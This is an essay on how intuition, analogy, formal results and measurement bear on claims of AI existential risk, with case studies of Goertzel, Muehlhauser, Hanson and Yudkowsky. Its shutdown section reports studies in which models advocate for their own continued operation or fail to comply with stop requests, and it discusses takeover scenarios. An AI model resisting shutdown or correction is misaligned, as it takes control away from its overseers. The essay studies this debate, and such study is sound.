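# Intuition and technical understanding in arguments about AI risk

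## What separates an intuition about AI risk from a technical argument?

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or humanity's permanent collapse or loss of control. Participants fall roughly into the concerned, who give such a catastrophe a substantial probability this century, and the sceptical, who give it a very small one. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as a reason. People on each side suspect that the other side's confidence comes from a feeling about what intelligence is and does, and some hold that only knowledge of how AI systems work can settle the debate.

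### The basic argument

The usual case for existential risk has a starting condition and three claims. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out an outline of it in order to look for holes ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It goes like this:

1. People build AI systems far more capable than humans. Grace treats this as a condition and does not argue for it.
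2. Those systems are goal-directed, meaning that the best way to predict them is to assume that they select actions for their effect on some outcome. Companies would pay for such systems, training might produce them even if nobody intends it, and a system with slightly inconsistent goals may face pressure to make them consistent.
3. Their goals are terrible by human lights. Nobody knows how to write down what humans want, or how to give a machine a goal of one's choosing. An AI whose only aim is company revenue could be useful for a time and then pursue revenue in ways that wreck the society around it. The general name for this is misalignment: an AI system pursuing ends its developers or users did not intend.
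4. They prevail, either quickly, through rapid self-improvement or some very powerful technology, or slowly, by accumulating more resources and influence than people do.

The steps in the outline follow from one another less closely than they seem to, partly because "goal-directed" can describe very different machines. Grace imagines a scale that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also works the windows, to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Customers will pay for something partway up that scale, but the danger comes from something near the top, and nothing in the outline shows that commercial demand reaches that far. Grace allows that someone may be able to fill gaps like this one. Filling it would take some knowledge of what kind of machine the usual methods produce, though, and she says she doesn't know.

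### Where the behaviour comes from

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network is a very long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are junk. During training, the network is given an example, such as a sentence with the last word missing, and makes a guess. A formula scores how far the guess was from the right answer. The training program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would have improved the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. After an enormous number of rounds, the guesses are good. Developers usually then train the network further on narrower material, such as sample answers to users' questions, or with scores based on which answers people preferred. Developers choose the data, the scoring formula and the size of the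 network, but they do not write the rules by which the finished network picks its words, and nobody can work out those rules just by looking at the weights.

An experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) illustrates this (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on sample answers). The researchers trained models on single questions and answers in which the answer treats the model's continued operation as worth preserving. They then ran the models through 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, each a conversation of up to eight turns. In one, a model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. No programmer had written a rule about help desks, but a separate judge gave the conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, meaning that the model clearly advocated for itself but did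 not refuse or deceive.

Grace uses this against the third step of the basic argument. Someone who lists human values by hand may well leave one out, much as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. Networks trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, though values may or may not be like faces in this respect. A concerned reader can worry, from the same fact about training, that developers will end up with something they never asked for and cannot inspect.

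### What a claim can rest on

An intuition is a judgement that someone holds with conviction but cannot lay out in steps for others to inspect. Ben Goertzel gave a clear example in 2012, when he was building OpenCog, an open-source attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with something like the breadth of human ability. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) records his correspondence with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of such machines. In it, Goertzel advised people to listen to intuition "even if the logical reasons for their promptings aren't apparent". He then considered a machine that tries to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. His working definition of intelligence was achieving complex goals in complex environments, and by that definition the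 machine could be very intelligent. He still felt that its goal was stupid, and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only in a sense that neither man's definition of intelligence covered, and that he had no idea what the part about the Cosmos meant. Goertzel's feeling may still be right, but he gave Muehlhauser no reasoning to check.

Other grounds give an opponent more to dispute. The claim that *a capable AI would resist shutdown* is a good test case, because people have defended it on all of them.

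Someone relying on intuition alone might picture a mind cleverer than any human and find it absurd that it would let anyone switch it off, while someone else might picture a computer and find it absurd that it would care. Neither can lose the argument, because neither has offered a step of reasoning that could be shown to be wrong. An outsider can check little more than how often each person's similar intuitions have been right before.

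**Analogy** is a bit stronger. For example, someone might argue that animals struggle when something threatens their lives, so a clever machine would too. An analogy fails if the two cases differ in a way that matters, and these clearly do, because animals descend from ancestors that survived, whereas a network comes from a training process that may have scored something else entirely. Analogies are also easy to make, and sceptics have their own. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but isn't going to eat him. The dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks.

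A **conceptual argument** works from general ideas such as goals, intelligence and incentives, with no model of a particular system. The conceptual argument about shutdown rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A machine that is off cannot finish any task, so staying on improves the odds of success for a wide range of goals. Machines with those goals will therefore probably try to stay on, and so will probably resist shutdown. One can refute this argument by finding a step that doesn't follow, and Thorstad thinks he has found two. First, a machine may have several goals at once, and if one of them is respect for what people want, staying on against their wishes serves some of its goals and damages others. Second, the risk argument needs machines that resist shutdown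 in the particular situations where continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, which would also ruin many of the goals a machine might have. A defender can reply that the machine won't give human wishes much weight. This may be true, but it is a new premise that needs its own support.

A **formal result** is a theorem that follows from stated mathematical assumptions. In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved one about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Given six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably choose to prevent the pressing. An obedient chatbot would not disprove the theorem, but an opponent can deny that real systems meet its assumptions. One assumption, roughly, is that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad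 replies that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care a good deal once a human had asked it to stop. Such a request is also evidence that carrying on may end badly. Researchers have used other theorems to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to the best-known theorems on power-seeking, that a result about most possible goals is little help in predicting how a given agent will behave.

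A **mechanistic account** names the parts and processes that produce a behaviour, which makes it possible to predict what would change if a part were altered. For shutdown, it would have to identify something inside the network, perhaps a pattern of internal activity that tips the output from stopping to continuing. If altering that pattern left the behaviour unchanged, the account would be refuted. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) sets up an intervention of this type on a small language model, which has to choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The intervention is meant to test whether changes to the model's internal activity can push it towards STOP without disturbing its answers to unrelated tasks. Such a method would be useful, but it would not fully explain the tendency because it would not show how it arose.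 The study also warns that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a motive to survive.

**Measurement** means putting systems in the situation and counting what they do. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of unfinished work and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent them. The models failed to comply in between 0.8% and 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting. These results contradict both the expectation that every capable model would always resist and the expectation of perfect obedience, but they don't explain why the models failed to comply. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the quantity of human writing about survival that models have absorbed. Counting today's failures also doesn't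 establish the claim that worries people most, which is that future systems will resist shutdown when the stakes are existential. That claim goes far beyond the finding that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and Thorstad argues that the existing experiments do little to support it.

Each of these grounds supports a narrower claim than the last. A feeling about minds covers every possible capable AI. The conceptual argument covers a wide range of goals, Thornley's theorem covers agents that satisfy his assumptions, and the shutdown counts cover seven models in three settings. But an opponent can check the narrower claims, and this is most of the difference between an intuition and an argument. An argument becomes technical when checking it requires mathematics or facts about actual systems.

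### Three things people mean by technical understanding

"You don't understand the technology" is a common retort in debates about AI risk, and it can mean at least three things: that a person lacks skill in building AI systems, has no mechanistic account of how they behave, or hasn't read the research literature on AI safety. It's easy to have one of these without the others, largely because of how training works. An engineer can gather the data, pick the scoring formula, run the training procedure and end up with a working system while learning very little about why it gives the answers it does.

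People can carry out a procedure correctly without understanding it. *Gears in understanding*, a 2017 essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, gives the example of a pupil who adds 25 and 18 and carries the 1 correctly every time without knowing what the 1 stands for. People can also understand how something works without having the practical skills to build it. Someone who takes small networks apart may be able to explain one behaviour in detail but have no idea how to run a large training project. A philosopher can follow every argument in the shutdown literature without having trained a model, and a very good engineer may never have read a paper on the subject.

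Being able to build AI doesn't determine a person's opinion of its risks. Benjamin Kuipers, who works with these technologies, writes in *What about the Singularity?* that on some days they frighten him. He imagines his lab building a human-level AI around noon one Friday and everyone going off to celebrate with the computers still running. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, had spent many months working on an AI algorithm and was "not remotely worried". Two people can't show what AI builders think as a group, but they do show that experience building AI doesn't settle the argument for either side.

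### Two tests of understanding

Writers on LessWrong have proposed two tests that people can use to check whether they understand a claim about AI or are only repeating it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part Of You* proposes testing a belief by whether you could regenerate it if somebody deleted it from your mind. If a physicist tells you that light is waves, but you would have expected nothing different had she said it was made of little curvy things, you have only learned some words. If you lost them, you would have to ask a physicist again. The essay also describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for every sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for every sheep that returns. An apprentice who only copies him is stuck as soon as an extra pebble falls in by accident. The test comes in degrees, since noticing that there is a theorem to prove is harder than rebuilding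 a lost proof of Pythagoras' theorem, and coming up with the idea of proof is harder still.

*Gears in understanding* tests a model by how firmly its parts constrain one another. Its example is an opaque box with a gear sticking out at each end. If you turn the left gear, the right one could turn in either direction as far as you can tell, so if Joe looks inside and says "clockwise", you may as well believe him, and more so if his friends agree. If you open the box and see how the gears mesh, you can work out the answer yourself, and you can also say what would happen if one gear sat on a sliding track instead. If Joe's answer doesn't fit, then either he is wrong or your picture of the gears is, regardless of how many friends agree with him. The essay's questions about a model follow from this. How much else would you learn if the model turned out false? Can you imagine one part being different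 while the rest stays the same? If you forgot a part, could you work it out from the others?

The two tests can give different results for the shutdown claim. Someone who picked it up from a famous scientist's interview fails the deletion test, because she would have to find the interview again. Someone who knows the argument from instrumental convergence passes, because she can rebuild the claim from the idea of a goal and the fact that a machine achieves nothing while it is off. But if she is asked what would change if the developers had trained the system to stop on request, she may discover that her model of the system doesn't include training. The engineer who ran the training does include it in her model, but she may still be unable to say which feature of the training produced the behaviour.

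Neither test measures whether a model is true, and *Gears in understanding* makes that distinction explicit. A medieval astronomer could have rebuilt the Earth-centered model of the planets from its parts and explained what would follow from changing one of them, even though the model was wrong. In the discussion beneath the essay, the author also concedes that he has no precise definition of the property he is describing. People have to actually take the tests, because it is too easy to imagine passing them. A commenter there quotes a summary of work by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people overestimate how well they understand toilets and combination locks until someone asks them to explain the mechanism.

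### Goertzel and Muehlhauser

Goertzel's dispute with the Singularity Institute began before the 2012 correspondence. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) used "Scary Idea" for the view that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. He said he could not find the argument for this laid out anywhere, so he put one together himself from four claims. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into something that does not respect them. Third, past a certain level of intelligence, an AGI would fairly probably improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it. Fourth, unless that self-improvement started from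 a provably friendly design, it would very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was much less impressed by the rest. He added that showing something scary is possible does not show that it is likely. One reader quoted that remark in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* and asked the Institute to set out its reasoning "concisely and mathematically", with probabilities.

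Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed on several points, including that AGI was likely this century and that it was a potential existential risk, but in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) they disagreed about instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that certain intermediate aims are useful for a "wide range" of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted that the aims are widely useful but denied that this makes many agents likely to pursue them. He said the conclusion would come closer to following if the aims were useful for nearly all feasible goals, but he would dispute that premise.

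Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system makes plans instead of following fixed rules, so it will discover the useful aims and get around any rule that forbids them. He thought a superhuman AGI would almost certainly push the world towards something other than what people want. Goertzel doubted that a word like "optimizing" would fit such a mind. He compared using the word to a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but incomplete. Muehlhauser decided that the discussion had reached diminishing returns and let Goertzel have the last word.

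Goertzel said that both sides were using reason to serve their intuitions, and that their arguments supported much weaker claims than the ones they felt sure of. In his view, Muehlhauser's colleagues felt sure of the Scary Idea but could argue only that superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone". They felt sure that intelligent agents converge strongly on the same aims but could argue only that a "wide range" of them do. He said the same of his own case, where he had a strong intuition that OpenCog could become a human-level intelligence and that, with the right upbringing, it would turn out benevolent and help bring about a very good future. He could fully defend only the claim that this seemed plausible and might happen.

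Goertzel's criticism isn't quite fair to Muehlhauser, who had just argued for an "almost certainly". But that argument assumed that a superhuman mind would be an optimizer of some kind, and when Goertzel didn't accept this, Muehlhauser referred him to an earlier paper without arguing the point further. Still, Goertzel was right that the modest versions of their claims don't contradict each other. Superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone, and a well-raised OpenCog might also turn out benevolent, so their disagreement was almost entirely about the part that neither man could argue for.

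In May 2012, the LessWrong post *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* suggested that bystanders weigh how reliable each side's intuitions are. A commenter brought up Goertzel's dot-com-era AGI company, which had employed more than 100 people and which he believed was close to success when the bubble burst.

Goertzel thought a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but that getting somebody else's project banned takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. He could recruit people to OpenCog because they came to share his intuition, but he did not think the Institute could stop work like his with only an intuition of its own.

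## Which intuitions about intelligence do the two sides start from?

Goertzel and Muehlhauser both felt more certain than their arguments justified, as have others. The feelings behind the debate draw on the same few pictures, most of which compare AI with something more familiar, such as a rival species, a hammer, or a cat that won't get into its carrier.

### What the concerned start from

The oldest idea is that a smarter species pushes aside a less intelligent one. The writer Samuel Butler wrote in an 1863 letter, quoted in TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*, "We are ourselves creating our own successors." Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training and warned of "nonhuman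 minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who quote the institute's letter in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. They found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, and they think the comparison itself suggests a rival that will one day surpass people. This may well explain why the idea comes so easily, but it could be popular for bad reasons and still be accurate.

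Yudkowsky's best-known intuition is that all humans are close together in intelligence. In a 2008 essay he complained that people picture intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein, when a scale that included mice and chimpanzees would put those two at almost the same point. A machine climbing that scale might take decades to reach the village idiot and pass Einstein soon afterwards. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, includes some of his arguments for this. He wrote that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in roughly five million years, and that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. He also doubted that the easy improvements would happen to run out near the human level rather than far above it. Nobody has measured this scale, though. Humans also inherit a language and thousands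 of years of other people's discoveries, so the gap between a human and a chimpanzee isn't all in the brain.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute), compare AI training to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible. People inherited a liking for sex, which led to descendants under the conditions of the time. Then they invented contraception and could have sex without having children. Most people who learn what evolution selected for don't feel obliged to act on it. The book argues that training similarly selects for behaviour that scores well, and that a capable system could end up wanting something that merely happened to accompany good scores.

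The contraception case is bleaker than the story of King Midas, which people worried about AI also often cite. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes the story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Midas got exactly what he asked for and found that he couldn't eat gold, so a more careful wish might have saved him. A more careful wish wouldn't help in the contraception case, because the system never adopts the wish as its own goal.

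The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the evolution analogy in a 2025 review of the book. He pointed out that evolution couldn't look ahead or inspect what it was producing, whereas AI developers can test a system in many different situations, including ones designed to expose bad behavior, and can change the training if they dislike the results. Defenders of the analogy answer that developers see what a system does but have to guess at its goals. Learning how good those guesses can get requires studying AI training rather than human evolution.

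### What the sceptical start from

Some sceptics expect decency to come with intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values", as Swoboda and colleagues report. Goertzel felt similarly about the Mickey Mouse machine. Those concerned about AI risk reply with the contraception story again. It shows that a mind can know perfectly well what its maker wanted and not care, though it doesn't show how often this would happen.

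Other sceptics doubt that a machine would care about anything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, though surveys find AI experts divided over whether it is a tool or an agent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that AI would remain a tool. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans have both. On their account, the drive comes from evolution, which favoured animals that fought for survival and rank, and intelligence does not produce it. LeCun has since pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another, whereas chimpanzees and baboons live in groups and compete for rank.

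A third group of intuitions is about power. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. People still share it, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June. Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think up ways to persuade it, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't make it. To answer the objection that Hawking was disabled, Cegłowski also imagines a muscular Einstein. Einstein would have to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might resist quite well. In Cegłowski's analogy, an AI on a server is in Hawking's position because it would have to talk people into doing things for it.

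### A test for analogies

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which comparisons to use for AI, but each gave a useful example of how comparisons work. In Hanson's example, a hammer and a mask might have a similar texture and colour balance. That similarity helps someone who wants to know how the hammer would look on the wall, but not someone who wants to know how hard it would be to carry in a tool kit.

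Yudkowsky's example was the death of Socrates. One can predict that hemlock will kill him because he is human and other humans have died of it, or because hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle, and Socrates has nerves and muscles. From the coniine explanation, one can also predict that hemlock is dangerous to a dog, which doesn't resemble Socrates but has nerves and muscles, and harmless to a marble statue that looks exactly like him.

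These examples suggest three questions for any analogy about AI. What feature are the two cases supposed to share? Did that feature cause the outcome in the familiar case? Does the AI case have it?

Cegłowski's example of Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier is a weak analogy for AI. Both cases involve a large gap in intelligence, but Hawking fails because the cat doesn't understand speech and he can't use his arms. Vets of ordinary intelligence get cats into carriers every day. An AI would be dealing with people, who understand speech and will do a great deal for money. Cegłowski also argues that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat, but an AI that has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing is less likely to have this problem. The example does show that intelligence and power are different things,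 but it is little evidence of how much power a machine could get by talking.

### The species analogy

Humans differ from gorillas in many ways, but the species analogy uses only intelligence to explain why humans decide what happens to gorillas and not the other way around.

Intelligence must have had a lot to do with humans' dominance over other animals, because they didn't achieve it by strength. Yudkowsky describes the contest as "the gun against a lion's paws". But humans took a very long time to develop guns. By Hanson's rough dates, humans appeared about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. For most of that time humans controlled little, even after their brains had become about as good as ours. They also needed large populations, and a stock of tools and knowledge that each generation could pass on. Cegłowski adds the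 example of Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s, when soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks tried to cull the birds, which scattered and wore them down. The more intelligent side doesn't win every encounter, but humans still decide how much of Australia is farmland.

Intelligence doesn't supply a motive either. People who cleared the forests where gorillas lived wanted the land, and most had nothing against gorillas and no wish to rule them. So the cause in this case was a combination of intelligence, the accumulated means to act on it, and wants that used up what the other species lived on.

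The basic argument assumes that the AI has the intelligence. An AI could get the means more easily than early humans did, since it can start from what people have already written down. The harder question is what it would want. A sceptic's best reply is that gorillas didn't make humans, so they had no chance to choose what early humans would want, test them, or keep only the ones that behaved well. AI developers can try to do all of these. People who are concerned about AI risk answer that choosing the training data and the scoring formula is not the same as choosing what the system wants. Their evidence is that humans use contraception even though evolution selected them for reproducing. The species analogy therefore depends on the evolution analogy for its claim about what an AI would want, which is where the two sides disagree.

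If a machine were far more capable than people and wanted things that people need, people would probably lose. The gorilla analogy still supports this conditional claim, which is worth knowing, and the example of Hawking's cat doesn't refute it. But the analogy doesn't show how likely such a machine is to want those things.

### The tool analogy

The simple form of the tool analogy fails sooner, because being made to serve a purpose doesn't make something safe. People make both hammers and AI systems for a purpose, but they also breed guard dogs for one, and guard dogs sometimes bite harmless visitors. Hammers don't turn on their owners because nothing in a hammer selects one action over another. A program that labels photographs is a lot like a hammer in this respect. A program that is told to fix a company's software and works out for itself what to try next is much less like one, and customers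 will pay for that program because they don't want to supervise it.

LeCun's version is stronger because it names a cause, a history of competing for rank. His comparison between orangutans and chimpanzees is a rough test of that cause, since the two are about equally intelligent but differ in that history. There are only a few species to compare and they differ in other ways, but this is still some evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. AI systems have no ancestors that fought over rank. They do learn from the writing of a species that did, and one of the shutdown studies already mentioned attributes chatbots' self-preservation language to this. LeCun could answer that a machine can repeat the words without having the drive.

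The best reply to LeCun is that a machine could be dangerous without any wish to dominate, as the people who cleared the forests were. If instrumental convergence holds, even a machine with a dull goal could be dangerous for the same reason, though Thorstad's objections apply here too.

Cegłowski answers this reply too, with the example of a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his days lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*. He suggests that a superintelligence might also do little, except persuade people to bring it brownies. The roommate is a good counterexample to the claim that every intelligent mind must want to improve itself or conquer anything. The example is less reassuring about AI companies, because a company that built such an idle system would keep training it until it did some work. But Grace's thermostat example illustrates how this commercial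 pressure may stop well short of anything dangerous.

A sceptic can therefore keep the tool analogy's premise that drives have to come from somewhere. But to claim that AI systems won't acquire drives, the sceptic needs an argument about how people will build and train them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on untested ideas

The AI systems that both sides care about don't exist yet, so people have to decide what kind of reasoning applies to them. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 blog debate on this. They had set out to discuss "foom", the idea that a single AI could improve itself so fast that it went from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few developments in history would match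 its impact.

Hanson started from the career of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. Hanson argued that if rapid self-improvement was ever going to let a small group take over the world, this looked like a very good opportunity. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community.

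Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the right method depended on the problem. For a moon rocket, whose parts behave predictably, engineers can calculate a path that nothing has ever flown. For a problem that closely resembles many earlier ones, and where people tend to be too optimistic, it's better to ignore the details and look at how the earlier ones went. But when the underlying causes change, he said, past cases are no longer a guide, and the best anyone can do is picture the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. His example was the steady improvement in computer chips, which human engineers produce. If those engineers could think a million times faster, the improvement ought to speed up. He would be "downright indignant" if it didn't, though he couldn't say how large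 the speedup would be.

Hanson thought it was far too easy to come up with new ideas of this sort. He wanted ideas about AI to have worked on familiar cases first, just as someone who explains voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby before trusting the explanation. His own ideas came from research on economic growth, where thousands of people had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky had developed his himself. A writer at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would come gradually and without a single dominant winner. But the writer was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, because the writer considered observation a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

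Yudkowsky's answer was the origin of life. Before the first self-copying molecule, nothing in the universe had copied itself with occasional errors that made some copies better at copying. No earlier trend would have revealed what was coming. He asked Hanson how someone would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before then. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Yudkowsky had also admitted that, watching that first molecule, he might not have foreseen birds and might have expected it to spread no further than the edge of the tidal pool.

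Years later, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own favourite set of past cases, and said that Hanson's favourites were the farming and industrial revolutions. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson denied that he had one true analogy and claimed only that history gives a useful but weak starting estimate. He argued that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but only three events (the arrivals of humans, farming and industry) raised the overall growth rate suddenly and permanently. AIs' ability to redesign their own minds would be one more factor, so without some special reason to single it out, it probably wouldn't cause a fourth such rise.

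Hanson's rule is safer for most purposes because it stops people from trusting untested stories. But it doesn't determine which tested ideas apply to AI. Yudkowsky noticed this when he objected that using a single word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly decides the argument by itself. Somebody had to judge that these things belong together, and economists' work on growth doesn't show whether that judgement was right. Yudkowsky's rule has a worse problem, because people can always claim that what worries them has no precedent and so avoid most of the available checks. Hanson himself put the chance that his historical pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

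Physicists' reasoning about the first atomic bomb test is an example that could satisfy both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists of 1945, who had to consider whether the test would set fire to the atmosphere. They had no earlier bombs to compare it with, but he says they could still work out an answer and trust it because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. The event was new, as in Yudkowsky's cases, but the ideas had already been tested elsewhere, as Hanson wanted. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had similarly well-tested ideas about intelligence. Hanson was borrowing from the study of economies, and Yudkowsky said his own theory was only strong enough for loose, qualitative conclusions.

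### George Eliot's machines

Butler's letter shows that some of these intuitions are much older than computers, and a few people have treated their age as evidence against them. In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, Gross (2025) pointed to a chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Trost, an optimist, expects machines to free people from drudgery. Theophrastus worries that machines will outcompete people at all work, eventually including intellectual work, and that human abilities will wither. Eliot gave these worries to a character in an odd, playful dialogue, so they aren't exactly a forecast. The literary scholar Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the chapter as partly about how hard it is to imagine the future.

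One reader of Gross's post argued that if people could reach the main worries in 1879, before anyone knew any details of machine learning, then the modern arguments can't really rest on those details and more likely rest on a feeling that artificial minds are bad or dangerous. Another reader answered that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics, and nobody thinks this makes the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane less technical. People can have an idea for poor reasons before anyone finds good ones. The same reader added that the argument works equally well in reverse, since many people in the 19th century must have felt that machines are tools and tools always serve their masters.

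The critic replied that he was talking about people who think a catastrophe more likely than not, rather than about whether one is possible, which is easy to believe without much evidence. He proposed asking how confident such a person would have been from abstract reasoning available in the 19th century. If that reasoning would have brought her to 5% and the facts about modern systems then took her to 95%, her belief is mostly technical, but if the reasoning alone would have brought her to 95%, the technical facts add almost nothing. Several readers pointed out that Yudkowsky's worries came well before neural networks took over the field. This means that his worries didn't begin with how today's systems work, though it may also clear him of pretending that they did. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has a related objection to confident arguments from first principles.

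Another reader thought the word "technical" was a distraction. When someone warns of a flood, knowing where the water is coming from and how the land lies matters more than having studied hydrodynamics. That seems right, although the person giving the warning does need to know the land. If so, the critic can't refute the modern case just by showing that it is old or that it isn't about machine learning.

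In the flight analogy, people correctly expected flying machines before they had aerodynamics. They had evidence, because birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Birds didn't show which machine would fly, or when, and their example misled many inventors into building wings that flapped. Human brains are similar evidence for machine intelligence, since they show that matter can think. For a catastrophe, the closest precedent is what humans did to other species, so anyone who uses the flight analogy to defend the concerned view is relying on the gorilla comparison again.

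## When does an intuition deserve trust?

People can feel very sure of the gorilla or hammer comparison, but that confidence could come from real skill or have almost no basis. Psychologists have studied how to tell the difference in other fields, including firefighting, nursing and stock picking.

### Intuition as recognition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together. Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose quick judgements were very good, while Kahneman had run experiments in which quick judgements went wrong. They expected to disagree about a lot but found that they mostly agreed.

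Both accepted a definition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A master recognises a promising move much as a child recognises a dog. Simon and a colleague estimated that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

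Klein found something similar in the commanders of fire crews. Under pressure, most considered only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and considered another only if they couldn't fix the first. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers worked out which signs the nurses were using by asking them about particular cases. Some of the signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. So people can have good reasons for a correct judgment even when they can't say what those reasons are.

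Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he had got to know each candidate and could tell how they would do, but figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Even after learning this, he felt the same confidence about new candidates.

The two men concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. It often depends on how consistent a person's information is, whatever its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure. They proposed asking instead whether the environment contains stable regularities and whether the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A building about to collapse probably gives some early sign, but public information is unlikely to reveal which stock will rise, because the price would already reflect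 it. Regularities can also be statistical, as in poker, where even good players lose many hands.

Many people meet both conditions for one part of their job and not for another. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman worried most about professionals such as financial analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and then become just as confident in their long-term ones.

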